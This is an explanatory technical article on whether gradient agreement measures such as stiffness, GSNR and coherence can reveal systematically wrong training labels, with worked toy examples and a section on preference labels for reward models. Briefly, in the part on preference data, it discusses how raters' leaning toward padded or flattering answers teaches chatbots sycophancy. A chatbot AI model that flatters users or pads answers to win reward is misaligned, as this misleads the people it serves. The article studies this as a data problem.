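# Can Gradient Geometry Reveal Systematically Wrong Training Labels?

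## Labels, gradients and the kinds of label error

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. The labels come from paid annotators, hand-written rules or text found beside the image on the web, and all of these sources produce errors. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, give a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for the reported share of wrong labels in real-world datasets. Whoever trains the model sees the observed label, which is the one in the training set, but usually has no access to the true label, which is the one a correct judge would have given.

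During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and examples that share a pattern push in similar directions. A mislabelled example may therefore stand out because its push matches that of no other example. This makes gradients an attractive way to find random errors. It is much less clear whether they help when the errors follow a rule, as when people who rate a chatbot's answers regularly favour the longer one, because examples that are wrong in the same way may also push in the same direction.

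### Gradients and the training step

A neural network computes its output from the input and from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. The loss measures how badly the output fits the observed label on one example, and training tries to lower the average loss over the training set. The per-example gradient g_i is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on example i rises as that parameter grows. Moving the parameters a little way against g_i therefore lowers the loss on example i. Gradient descent moves them against the average of all m gradients:

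w_new = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m) / m

The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, but this makes no essential difference.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a toy case small enough to work by hand. The model has six parameters, all zero at the start. Its output is the weighted sum w·x of six input numbers, and its loss is ½(y − w·x)², where y is the label. The first training example has input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and label 1, the second has input (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) and label −1, and two more follow the same scheme. Each example thus has one feature to itself, while the sixth feature is common to all four and always matches the label. Leaving out a minus sign that they share, the four gradients are

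(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

and their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1). The common component is four times as strong as any private one, because all four examples contribute to it. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step gives w = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.4). The output for the first example moves from 0 to 0.5 and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A fifth example, kept out of training, has input (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) and label −1. Its loss falls as well, from 0.5 to 0.18, and it does so entirely through the sixth parameter.

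If the common feature is instead zero in every example, the same step lowers each training loss only to 0.405, and the loss on the fifth example stays at 0.5. Further steps will fit all four training labels perfectly, but the model will still output 0 for the fifth example.

Two numbers measure how closely a pair of gradients agree. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A short step of size η against g_j alone changes the loss on example i by about −η(g_i·g_j). In the toy case the first two gradients have dot product 1, so a step of 0.1 on the second example should lower the loss on the first by about 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.095. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, giving a number from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), with 0 for perpendicular directions. The first two gradients have cosine 0.5,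 which would be 0 without the common feature. The choice between the two measures matters because badly fitted examples tend to have long gradients, and the dot product mixes that length with the direction. Averaging such agreement over a set of examples and normalising it leads to the measure called coherence.

The toy case also shows why label errors might be visible in the gradients, and why they might not. If an annotator had labelled the first example −1, its gradient would reverse, and its cosine with each of the other three would drop from 0.5 to −0.5. If the annotator had mislabelled the first two examples in this way, those two would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with each of the remaining two, and the geometry alone would not show which pair was wrong. If three of the four labels were reversed, the single correct one would be the odd one out.

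### Memorization and generalization

A model generalizes when it also does well on new examples. It memorizes an example when it fits that example through features peculiar to it, which don't help with other examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can memorize an entire training set. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a random one and trained the usual networks with unchanged settings. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted 100% of the training labels whether they were true or random. Without special measures against overfitting, it classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing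 would give 10%.

The result extended beyond small images to ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. There, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the purpose. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The usual regularizers, which are meant to discourage overfitting, mostly failed to stop networks from fitting random labels, although an older network, AlexNet, failed to converge on them when trained with a penalty on large parameters.

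In a variant more relevant to label errors, Zhang and colleagues gave each label only some probability of being replaced at random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the error on new images rose steadily towards 90%. The same network can therefore learn what the correct labels have in common and also memorize the wrong ones. A perfect fit at the end of training is no evidence that a label is right, so a detector has to examine how the model came to fit it.

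*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiment that deep learning generalizes well without having a simple model class, which classical theory would have used to explain the success. Chatterjee and Zielinski look for the explanation in how gradient descent averages gradients across examples. When examples share patterns, their gradients add up and the shared patterns dominate. When they share none, gradient descent fits each example separately, as in the toy data without the common feature.

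### How labels go wrong

Scattered errors occur at random. The standard model for them is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same probability δ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.18, a cat gets the label "truck" with probability 0.02 and the label "dog" with the same probability.

Real annotators confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. Class-conditional noise models this with a table of probabilities, one for each pair of true and observed class. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) follows a common recipe for CIFAR-10, which relabels a fixed share of cats as dogs, deer as horses, birds as airplanes and trucks as automobiles, and leaves the other classes unchanged. The chance of error depends only on the true class, so a sharp photograph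 of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled "dog" as a blurred one.

Without that last assumption, noise is instance-dependent, meaning that the probability of error can vary with the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such errors by degrading images step by step. For example, as the contrast drops in a picture of a dog, the fur and snout disappear and leave a silhouette that could be a cat's. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9 once noise has thickened its strokes enough to close the open top.

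Systematic errors follow a rule, so similar inputs get the same kind of wrong label. The usual taxonomy doesn't list them separately. Formally, they are instance-dependent noise in which errors are likely where some recognisable feature is present and unlikely elsewhere, though the line between them and other instance-dependent noise is a matter of degree. Hand-written labelling rules are an obvious source. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) mention fraud detection and cyber security, where experts write such rules because checking each case takes too long. A faulty rule then produces the same error in every case that matches it.

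Judgements of AI answers are another source of systematic label errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs of answers to the question of what regular exercise is good for. In one pair, the first answer says in a dozen words that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress, and the second pads the same content to several times the length. In another pair, the second answer begins by congratulating the user on an insightful question. A rater who always picks the padded or flattering answer makes systematic errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) documents that length sways human judgements, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how models pick up raters' preference for agreement.

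All of this assumes that a true label exists. When an input can have several answers, George and colleagues propose counting a label as wrong if its probability given the input is below a chosen threshold. If 99% of competent judges would choose one label and 1% another, the minority label falls below any sensible threshold. If they would split 60 to 40, neither label should count as an error. Many comparisons between two decent answers are like the second case.

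### Preference labels and reward models

Developers use such comparisons to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and records which is better. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score, learns to predict these choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

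The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it as follows. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) turns the probability into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference of the scores matters. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices then amounts to minimising, for each pair, the loss

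−log σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r that of the rejected one. At equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, 2.13.

The gradient of this loss is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, times −(1 − σ(r_c − r_r)), a factor that shrinks in magnitude as the model scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one. Choosing the other answer reverses the gradient's direction, so a wrong preference label acts much like the reversed label in the toy case. If raters keep choosing the longer answer, those pairs can push the model towards rewarding length, whether or not the longer answer was better.

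Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why such a lean matters more than its size suggests. Suppose raters normally prefer some kind of answer with probability p₀, but a fraction f of the annotations come from conditions that shift this probability by δ. The rate in the data is then p₀ + fδ. Independent errors centred on the right value average out as labels accumulate, but fδ stays. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a rate of 0.50 becomes 0.53, and a reward model that fits it exactly gives the favoured answer an extra 0.12 points. Training the chatbot against that score multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These figures are illustrative and assume an ideal optimum. The paper proposes a hypothesis about raters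 under strain and does not measure the shift in any real dataset, but the arithmetic applies to any lean that raters share.

### Which labels, how many, and by what rule

"Detecting label errors" can mean finding out which individual labels are wrong, how many are wrong, or whether the labelling follows a wrong rule. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes a detector for single labels as a score for each example and a threshold above which an example counts as suspect. The score ranks the examples but doesn't determine how many to flag, which depends on the noise rate, the fraction of labels that are wrong. Some methods first estimate the number of wrong labels. MIT's lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* give an example with 100 images, in which the method estimates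 that ten of the images labeled "dog" show foxes. It then marks the ten "dog" images to which a classifier gives the highest probability of being a fox. Even if the estimate is exactly right, some of the marked images may be correctly labeled.

Finding a wrong rule is different from finding a single wrong label. A count over many thousands of comparisons could show that raters lean towards long answers by three percentage points, but it would not show that any particular comparison is mislabeled, because the longer answer is often better. The same problem arises with flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Conversely, someone can correct hundreds of single errors without noticing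 that they have a common cause, and the next batch of labels will then contain more of them.

### Scoring a detector

Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector flags 150 labels, including 60 of the wrong ones, its precision is 40% and its recall is 60%. Pickler and colleagues compare detectors by having each flag exactly as many labels as are wrong, which makes precision and recall equal. Only someone who already has the true labels can set the threshold this way.

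The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and chance gives 0.5. It is convenient for comparisons but can make a detector look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and a detector only sorts labels into flagged and unflagged. If it flags 100 labels, including 9 of the 10 wrong ones, its AUC is about 0.90, yet 91 of the flagged labels are correct. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks wrong labels as more trustworthy than right ones. A score that treats disagreement as a sign of error can be expected to do this when the wrong labels agree with one another more than the right ones do.

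## Measuring how far gradients agree

A dot product or cosine measures how far the gradients of two examples agree. A sample of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so describing a whole dataset requires some kind of average. Researchers have averaged by class, by parameter and over entire samples. The resulting measures preserve different information about the gradients, and at least one of them would not detect a wrong label at all.

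### Stiffness

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) call a network stiff when a small step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on others. They define two measures, both averaged over pairs of different examples. Sign stiffness is the average of sign(g_i·g_j), so a pair counts +1 if a step on one example helps the other and −1 if it hurts. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine between the two gradients. Both ignore the gradients' lengths. In the toy data of the previous section, sign stiffness is 1 and cosine stiffness is 0.5. Without the common feature, both are 0.

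One can also average only over pairs from two given classes, to see whether learning from sandals helps with boots. Fort and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing in ten classes, using a fixed subset of images (typically about 500 for a ten-class dataset). Before training, a step on one image helped only images of the same class. Stiffness between classes then rose as the network learned. When their networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards 0, first between classes and eventually within them, so that a step on one shirt no longer consistently helped or hurt other shirts. Stiffness followed much the same curve whether both images came from the training set, both from the validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), or one from each. This similarity is useful because only the mixed pairs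 measure generalization directly, but training pairs are always available.

Gradients also agree more when inputs are similar, even in ways the labels don't capture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in groups of five related ones. A network trained only on the class labels, without the groups, showed higher stiffness between classes in the same group than between classes in general. Within a class, stiffness fell as the distance between two images grew, and the distance at which it reached 0 shrank during training.

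### Signal and noise in each parameter

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, take one parameter at a time. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of parameter j is

r_j = (mean of g_ij)² / (variance of g_ij)

where g_ij is entry j of the gradient on example i, and the mean and variance run over the data distribution. If we treat the four toy examples as the whole distribution, the common parameter has the entry 1 in every gradient, hence no variance and an infinite ratio. A private parameter has the entry 1 once and 0 three times. Its mean is 1/4, its variance 3/16 and its ratio 1/3. Reversing the first label changes the common entries to −1, 1, 1, 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 3/4, and the ratio of the common parameter drops to 1/3 as well.

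The attraction of this measure is a formula that ties it to generalization. Let R be the expected fall in test loss from one training step, divided by the expected fall in training loss. For a small step on n training examples, Liu and colleagues derive

R = 1 − (1/n) × Σ_j W_j / (r_j + 1/n)

where W_j is the share of the fall in training loss that comes from parameter j. If every r_j is 0, R is 0 and nothing carries over to new examples. If all parameters have the same ratio r, the formula reduces to R = nr/(nr + 1). With 1,000 examples and r = 0.001, half of the improvement carries over. Very weak agreement therefore goes a long way in a large training set.

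The derivation assumes that the average gradients on training and test data follow the same distribution. This holds at a random starting point but fails once the model has fitted its training examples. Liu and colleagues compared both sides of the equation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images and eight network widths, and randomly changed up to half of the labels. The two sides were nearly equal early in training. They matched less closely later, but were still highly correlated even after 2,500 passes through the training set.

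They also trained networks on CIFAR images with real and with random labels. The training loss reached zero in both cases, but the average ratio rose early and remained high on real labels, while it stayed low throughout on random labels. Even with real labels, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a given parameter rose only from about 50% to about 56%. For most parameters, then, the gradient signs are close to evenly split across examples, even in a network that generalizes.

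### Coherence

The measure that the rest of the literature on this question leans on most is the coherence of Chatterjee and Zielinski. For a set of m examples it is the squared length of the mean gradient, divided by the mean squared length of the gradients:

α = ‖(g_1 + … + g_m)/m‖² / ((‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_m‖²)/m)

A small step of size η against the mean gradient lowers the average loss by η times the numerator. If each example had its own copy of the parameters and took its own step against its own gradient, the average loss would fall by η times the denominator, which is the most that steps of this kind could achieve. Coherence is the fraction of this ideal fall that the single shared step achieves. It is 1 when all gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel out. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes every dot product but not α.

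To read a value of α one needs to know what unrelated examples would give. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, an earlier statement of the theory, expands the squared length of the summed gradient into the squared lengths of the single gradients plus the dot products of all pairs of different examples. If the m gradients are perpendicular, the second part vanishes. The mean gradient then has 1/m of the average squared length, so α = 1/m. Multiplying by m turns this baseline into 1. For gradients of equal length, the same expansion gives

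mα = 1 + (m − 1) × c

where c is the average cosine between different examples. An example's step helps that example fully, which contributes the 1, and helps each of the m − 1 others in proportion to the cosine. So mα is the number of examples, itself included, that an average example helps.

In the toy data, the mean gradient is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), with squared length 5/4, and each example's gradient has squared length 2. So α = 5/8 and mα = 2.5, because each example helps itself fully and each of the other three half as much. Without the common feature, the mean gradient has squared length 1/4 and each example's gradient has squared length 1. Then α = 1/4 and mα = 1, which means each example helps only itself.

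Reversing one of the four toy labels lowers mα from 2.5 to 1, the value unrelated examples would give. With two reversed, it falls to 0.5 because the gradients of the two groups now oppose each other. With three reversed it returns to 1, and with all four reversed it returns to 2.5, so a completely mislabelled set is exactly as coherent as a completely correct one.

For a single parameter, coherence α equals r/(1 + r), where r is the GSNR. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that the α of a network is a weighted average of the α of its parts, with each part weighted by its share of the mean squared gradient length. The parts can be single parameters or whole layers. In the toy data, the common parameter has α = 1 and weight 1/2, and the four private parameters each have α = 1/4 and weight 1/8, so the overall α is 5/8.

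Coherence, α, takes only two running sums to compute, one for the mean gradient and one for the squared lengths, while the number of operations for stiffness over all pairs grows with m². But coherence can mislead. The number of helped examples, mα, grows with the sample, so its values are not comparable between samples of different sizes. Fitted examples have gradients near zero, and if only a fraction p of the examples still have a gradient, α shrinks to p times the coherence of that fraction, so it tends to fall late in training on any data. Gradients averaged over batches also agree more than those of single examples. For batches of k independent examples, coherence rises from α to kα/(1 + (k − 1)α), so a per-example value of 0.0008 becomes 0.074 with batches of 100.

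Papers use the word in different ways. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses it for a quantity computed from the loss curve alone, the actual fall in loss divided by the fall that the gradients predict for small steps. This quantity measures agreement between successive steps rather than between examples within one step, as α does, and the two measures can diverge when the loss surface curves.

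### Where the label enters

Labels enter these definitions only through the gradients. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, we can write their contribution explicitly. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its feature vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per class to get a score z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_l), and the loss is −log of the probability given to the observed label.

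Write y for the vector with a 1 at the observed label and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating the loss by the score of class k gives p_k − y_k, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Each score depends on W through z_k = Σ_d W_kd h_d, so by the chain rule the gradient entry for W_kd is (p_k − y_k)h_d. For two examples i and j, the dot product of the gradients is the sum of the products of such entries over all k and d. The sum splits in two:

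g_i·g_j = [(p_i − y_i)·(p_j − y_j)] × (h_i·h_j)

If the layer also adds a constant to each score, the second factor becomes h_i·h_j + 1. Several groups have used the factorization to reduce computation. *Deep Fishing* (2015) compares images by their gradients in the network AlexNet, whose last layer alone has about 4 million parameters. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) obtains all pairwise products in a batch with almost no computation beyond running the model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) applies the factorization to fully connected layers in general.

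The first factor is the relevant one for label errors. If a model gives each of ten classes probability 0.1, the vector p − y has −0.9 at the observed label and 0.1 in the other nine places. The first factor is then 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9 for two examples with the same observed label and 2 × (−0.09) + 8 × 0.01 = −0.1 for two with different observed labels. With K equally likely classes, the values are 1 − 1/K and −1/K. The gradients of two examples with similar features but different labels therefore oppose each other strongly with two classes and hardly at all with a thousand. The negative sign fits a result of Fort and colleagues for BERT, a language model that they trained further to judge how two sentences relate. Stiffness between its classes started below 0 and rose towards 0.

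The right-hand side of the identity contains the model's predictions, the observed labels and the features, but not the true labels. Two photographs of foxes labelled "dog" therefore produce the same dot product as two photographs of dogs with that label, provided their features and predictions match. The true labels can affect the dot product only indirectly, when the features or predictions already reflect them, for example because the model learned to separate foxes from dogs using other, correctly labelled images. Gradient agreement measures whether the observed labels are consistent, given the model's current features and predictions.

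That view changes with training, and the lengths change with it. Suppose the model now gives similar photographs of cats probability 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class. Two of these photographs labelled "cat" have a first factor of 0.009. For two labelled "dog" it is 1.81, about 200 times as much, because the model has nearly fitted the correct labels and is still far from fitting the wrong ones. For one labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", it is −0.09. By the dot product, the two mislabelled photographs therefore agree far more than the two correctly labelled ones. The cosine divides out the lengths, so the first factor becomes 1 for both pairs with matching labels. Even a cat labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "truck" have a positive first factor, 0.81 in the dot product, because both labels push the probability of "cat" down.

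The same reasoning covers reward models. If the last layer computes the score as r = v·h, the gradient of the preference loss with respect to v is a negative number times h_c − h_r, where h_c and h_r are the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. The dot product of the gradients from two comparisons is a positive number times the dot product of their feature differences, so the gradients agree when the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction in both comparisons. If some feature tracks length, the gradients from all comparisons in which the rater picked the longer answer share a component. Again, the formula does not depend on which answer was better.

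The gradient also factorizes in earlier layers, but with a different first factor. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* that at any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, an example's gradient is the product of that input and an error signal passed back from the output. The error signal is still computed from the observed label, not the true one.

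### From coherence to a small gap

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that coherent gradients make a model generalize because they make training stable, meaning that swapping one training example for another changes the resulting model little. If the gradients of many examples share a direction, removing one example matters little, because training on the others still moves the model in that direction. This lowers the loss on the removed example too, so the model improves on an example it never saw. If all gradients are perpendicular, only training on an example itself lowers its loss. The model then fits the example if it is in the training set and fails on it otherwise, and this difference between training and test loss is the generalization gap.

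Their theorem puts the argument into numbers. For T steps of gradient descent on m examples,

|gap| ≤ (L²/m) × Σ_t η_t × E_t × √(2(1 − α_t))

Here η_t is the size of step t, and α_t is the coherence just before it. The constant L limits how steeply the loss can change with the parameters, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. E_t is the product of (1 + η_k β) over all steps k after t.

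The proof compares two training runs that are identical except for one example. The runs separate when they reach that example, by a distance that depends on how much two random gradients differ. On average, this difference is at most √(2(1 − α)) times the root mean square gradient length, so higher coherence α lowers the bound. Later steps can widen the separation, and E_t accounts for this. An early separation has more steps in which to grow, so coherence matters more early in training than late.

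Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound "extremely loose" and useful only in a qualitative sense. In their measurements on real images, α in a sample of 50,000 peaked at about 40/50,000, or 0.0008, which makes the square root in the bound 1.4136. For perpendicular gradients it is 1.4142. This term therefore differs by only 0.04% between a dataset from which a network learns a great deal and one in which there is nothing to learn. The verbal argument may well be right, but the bound lends it little support. The implication also runs only from coherence to generalization, since a model can generalize with little coherence if the training set is large or the training short.

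The theorem compares the training loss with the loss on new examples from the same distribution, labels included. This condition matters more for wrong labels than the looseness does. If raters systematically favour long answers, the labels on new examples will favour them too. A model that has learned this preference then has a small gap between the two losses and generalizes well in the theorem's sense, while making the same wrong judgements as the raters.

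### Coherence on real and random data

For their main measurements, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, once on ImageNet and once on a version in which random pixels replaced every image. Neither run used the usual measures against overfitting. Both reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but only the run on real images did better than chance on new images. They computed coherence on 50,000 examples each time the training loss fell by another 1%.

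On the real images, mα began near 1, rose to about 40 within a few epochs, stayed around 20 while most of the learning happened and ended near 1. On the random images it rose and fell similarly but usually stayed below 5. An average example thus helped dozens of others among the real images, but only one or two among the random ones. If the gradients are equally long, even the peak of 40 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.0008. Two real images picked at random therefore have almost perpendicular gradients, and the effect comes from adding up tens of thousands of tiny agreements. Comparing an example's gradient with those of a handful of arbitrary others is therefore unlikely to show whether its label is right.

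The ResNet-50 figures are partly inferred. The network uses batch normalization, which rescales each example with statistics from its batch, so an example's loss depends on the rest of the batch and the example has no gradient of its own. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore measured the coherence of batch gradients and used it to calculate per-example coherence. They also left out the very first training steps, when coherence can be high even on random data because the gradients all point toward correcting the same poor starting point.

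In the shallower AlexNet, mα on random images also reached 40, as high as ResNet-50 on real ones. AlexNet's peak on real images was still more than twice as high and came much earlier in training, but no fixed threshold would have separated real from random images in both networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski found the explanation by computing coherence for each layer. In the first layer, mα was far higher on real images than on random ones, where it was about 1 because each image pushed the parameters in a different direction. In the fully connected layers near the output, mα was comparable on both. Since the network's α is a weighted average over layers, the upper layers obscured the difference in the first. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore call the whole-network measure a "blunt instrument" and leave a better one as an open problem.

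The AlexNet result matters for finding label errors because last-layer gradients take the least computation, and a method that used only those could have missed the difference between real and random images in this network. However, random pixels differ from wrong labels. A mislabelled photograph still shares edges and textures with other photographs, so its first-layer gradient may still agree with theirs. The random-label runs of Liu and colleagues are closer to the problem of label errors, and there the average over all parameters did separate random labels from real ones. In Chatterjee's experiments on digits, correctly labelled examples also contributed more to the early fall in loss than corrupted ones.

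### More recent tests

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) compares each example with the model's own weights instead of with other examples. An example's alignment is the cosine between −g_i, the direction in which it pushes the last layer, and that layer's weights w. The idea comes from a theoretical result that, on perfectly classifiable data, the weights settle into a fixed direction and the gradients come to point along it. The measure for the whole dataset is the mean alignment divided by a term that grows when a few examples have extreme values. Because the last-layer gradient has the closed form derived above, the calculation adds about 2.5 seconds to an epoch on ImageNet.

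They tested the measure by stopping training when it peaked and comparing the result with the usual practice of stopping when accuracy on a validation set peaks. On versions of CIFAR-10 with 9% and 17% wrong labels, a vision transformer stopped at the measure's peak classified 78.93% and 75.70% of the test images correctly, against 78.31% and 75.23% with a tenth of the data held out for validation. These gains are about as large as the spread between the three runs behind each figure, and with a convolutional network and 17% wrong labels, a smaller validation set did better than the measure. Still, the measure did about as well overall without using held-out labels. Peak alignment also correlated strongly with test accuracy across networks and noise levels. A rival measure, the average distance between gradients, failed as a stopping rule because one version stopped too early and another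 in most cases never triggered.

Here the weights summarize what the model has learned from the training set so far, so each example gets its own score. The quality of the score depends on the quality of that summary. At least 83% of the labels in these datasets were right, and the weights could be expected to reflect them. Hölzl and colleagues also prefer the last layer because, they say, gradients in earlier layers are less stable. This seems to conflict with the AlexNet measurements, although those involved a different kind of noise.

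Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* that low coherence and low test error can occur together in physical simulation. They trained two kinds of network to predict the next state of a flowing fluid from the present one. Such models are autoregressive, meaning that they take their own output as the next input to predict further ahead. The physical law is the same at every moment, so a model that had learned it should improve at all times when it trains on one. They measured this with an influence function, a dot product of gradients that accounts for how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction in parameter space. Influence faded quickly as the time between two states grew, and it was nearly absent between flows that began from different classes of initial conditions, although all of them obey the same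 equation.

Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between nearby states and have not learned the law. The networks still made accurate one-step predictions on test data because the test states resembled training states. Weak agreement between two groups of examples can therefore mean that the model treats them as separate tasks, even when both groups are labelled correctly. A detector that treated weak agreement as a sign of mislabelling would flag correct labels in such data.

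Li and colleagues ran the largest recent test of the link to generalization. They followed models during fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from other data. For each example, they took the absolute value of every entry in the gradient and divided by the total, which gives a profile of how the gradient is distributed over the parameters. They then measured how widely these profiles scatter around their mean. The profiles look alike if examples rely on common features, and spread out if each example relies on features of its own. In all 90 runs, which covered three language models and six tasks, the spread rose with the gap between training and validation accuracy. The association remained in 89 runs after they removed linear trends, so a common upward drift explains little of it. They found the same association in 20 runs with image models.

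Those results are correlations, but Li and colleagues also built artificial data in which they controlled how much of the useful information was private to single examples. Raising the private share from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the final accuracy gap from 0.185 to 0.527. This experiment is a larger version of the toy example with common and private features, and it supports the claim that fitting through private features produces the gap.

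Taking absolute values made their measure robust to gradients that flip sign between checkpoints, but it also removed information about the label. With two classes, switching an example's observed label reverses its gradient and changes its length. Taking absolute values undoes the reversal, and dividing by the total undoes the change in length. At any given state of the model, the spread over all examples is therefore exactly the same whether the labels in the sample are right, wrong or mixed.

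## Why scattered errors stand out

If gradients can expose a wrong label at all, they do so by comparing it with the other labels. The argument that this works for scattered errors comes from the theory of coherent gradients, and Chatterjee applied it to label noise in roughly these steps:

1. Correctly labelled examples share patterns, so their gradients partly agree.
2. Scattered errors follow no rule, so the gradients of mislabelled examples agree much less, both with one another and with those of correct examples.
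3. The correct examples therefore dominate the mean gradient.
4. Because gradient descent follows the mean gradient, the model learns the correct labels first and fits the wrong ones later, case by case.

We should then be able to recognise a wrong label during training by a gradient that points away from the mean gradient, or by a loss that falls late. Whether this works depends on the number of classes, how many labels are wrong and when in training we check. A small example shows all three effects.

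### Two flipped labels in ten

Suppose we have ten examples, each labeled 1 or −1. Each input has a quality feature equal to its true label, and a private feature that also equals the true label but is zero in every other example. The model is the linear one from the first section, with all weights at zero. An annotator then flips two of the labels.

After allowing for the signs of the features, a correctly labelled example pushes by 1 on the quality feature and by 1 on its private feature, and a flipped one pushes by −1 on both. The mean push is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 on the quality feature, 0.1 on each of the eight private features with right labels and −0.1 on the other two. The dot product of an example's own push with this mean is

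right label: 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7
flipped label: −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5

A small step therefore lowers the loss on each correctly labelled example and raises it on each flipped one. The sign of the dot product separates the two groups perfectly. It still does if we leave each example's own contribution out of the mean, which gives dot products of 0.5 for correctly labelled examples and −0.7 for flipped ones.

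However, the flipped labels agree with each other, as in the four-example toy case, because with two classes each example has only one possible wrong label. They stand out only because they are a minority. If the annotator flips five labels, all ten examples have a dot product of 0.1. If the annotator flips eight, the two correctly labeled examples have dot products of −0.5 and the eight mislabeled ones have 0.7. This matters for preference data, where each comparison has only two possible labels.

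The score's accuracy also depends on when in training it is computed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on the flipped examples rises from 0.5 to 0.81 over the first 14 steps, while the loss on the others falls to 0.11. The loss on the flipped examples then falls too, as the model begins to fit them through their private features. Late in training, the remaining error on a flipped example is four times that on a correct one, so the gradients of two flipped examples on the quality weight cancel those of eight correct ones. Each example's dot product with the mean gradient then comes only from its own contribution to that mean. Every dot product is therefore positive, and those for the flipped labels are 16 times as large as those for the correct ones. As a result, the score ranks the wrong labels as the most trustworthy, although it was perfect at the start of training.

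In the end the model fits all ten labels, with a weight of 6/11, or about 0.55, on the quality feature. The model still gives the right sign to a new example that has only this feature.

### Do correct labels agree more than wrong ones?

Random label errors stand out in real images. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet after assigning random labels to half of the training images, and measured coherence separately for the correctly labelled and corrupted images. Coherence was higher among the correctly labelled images, and the network learned them much faster.

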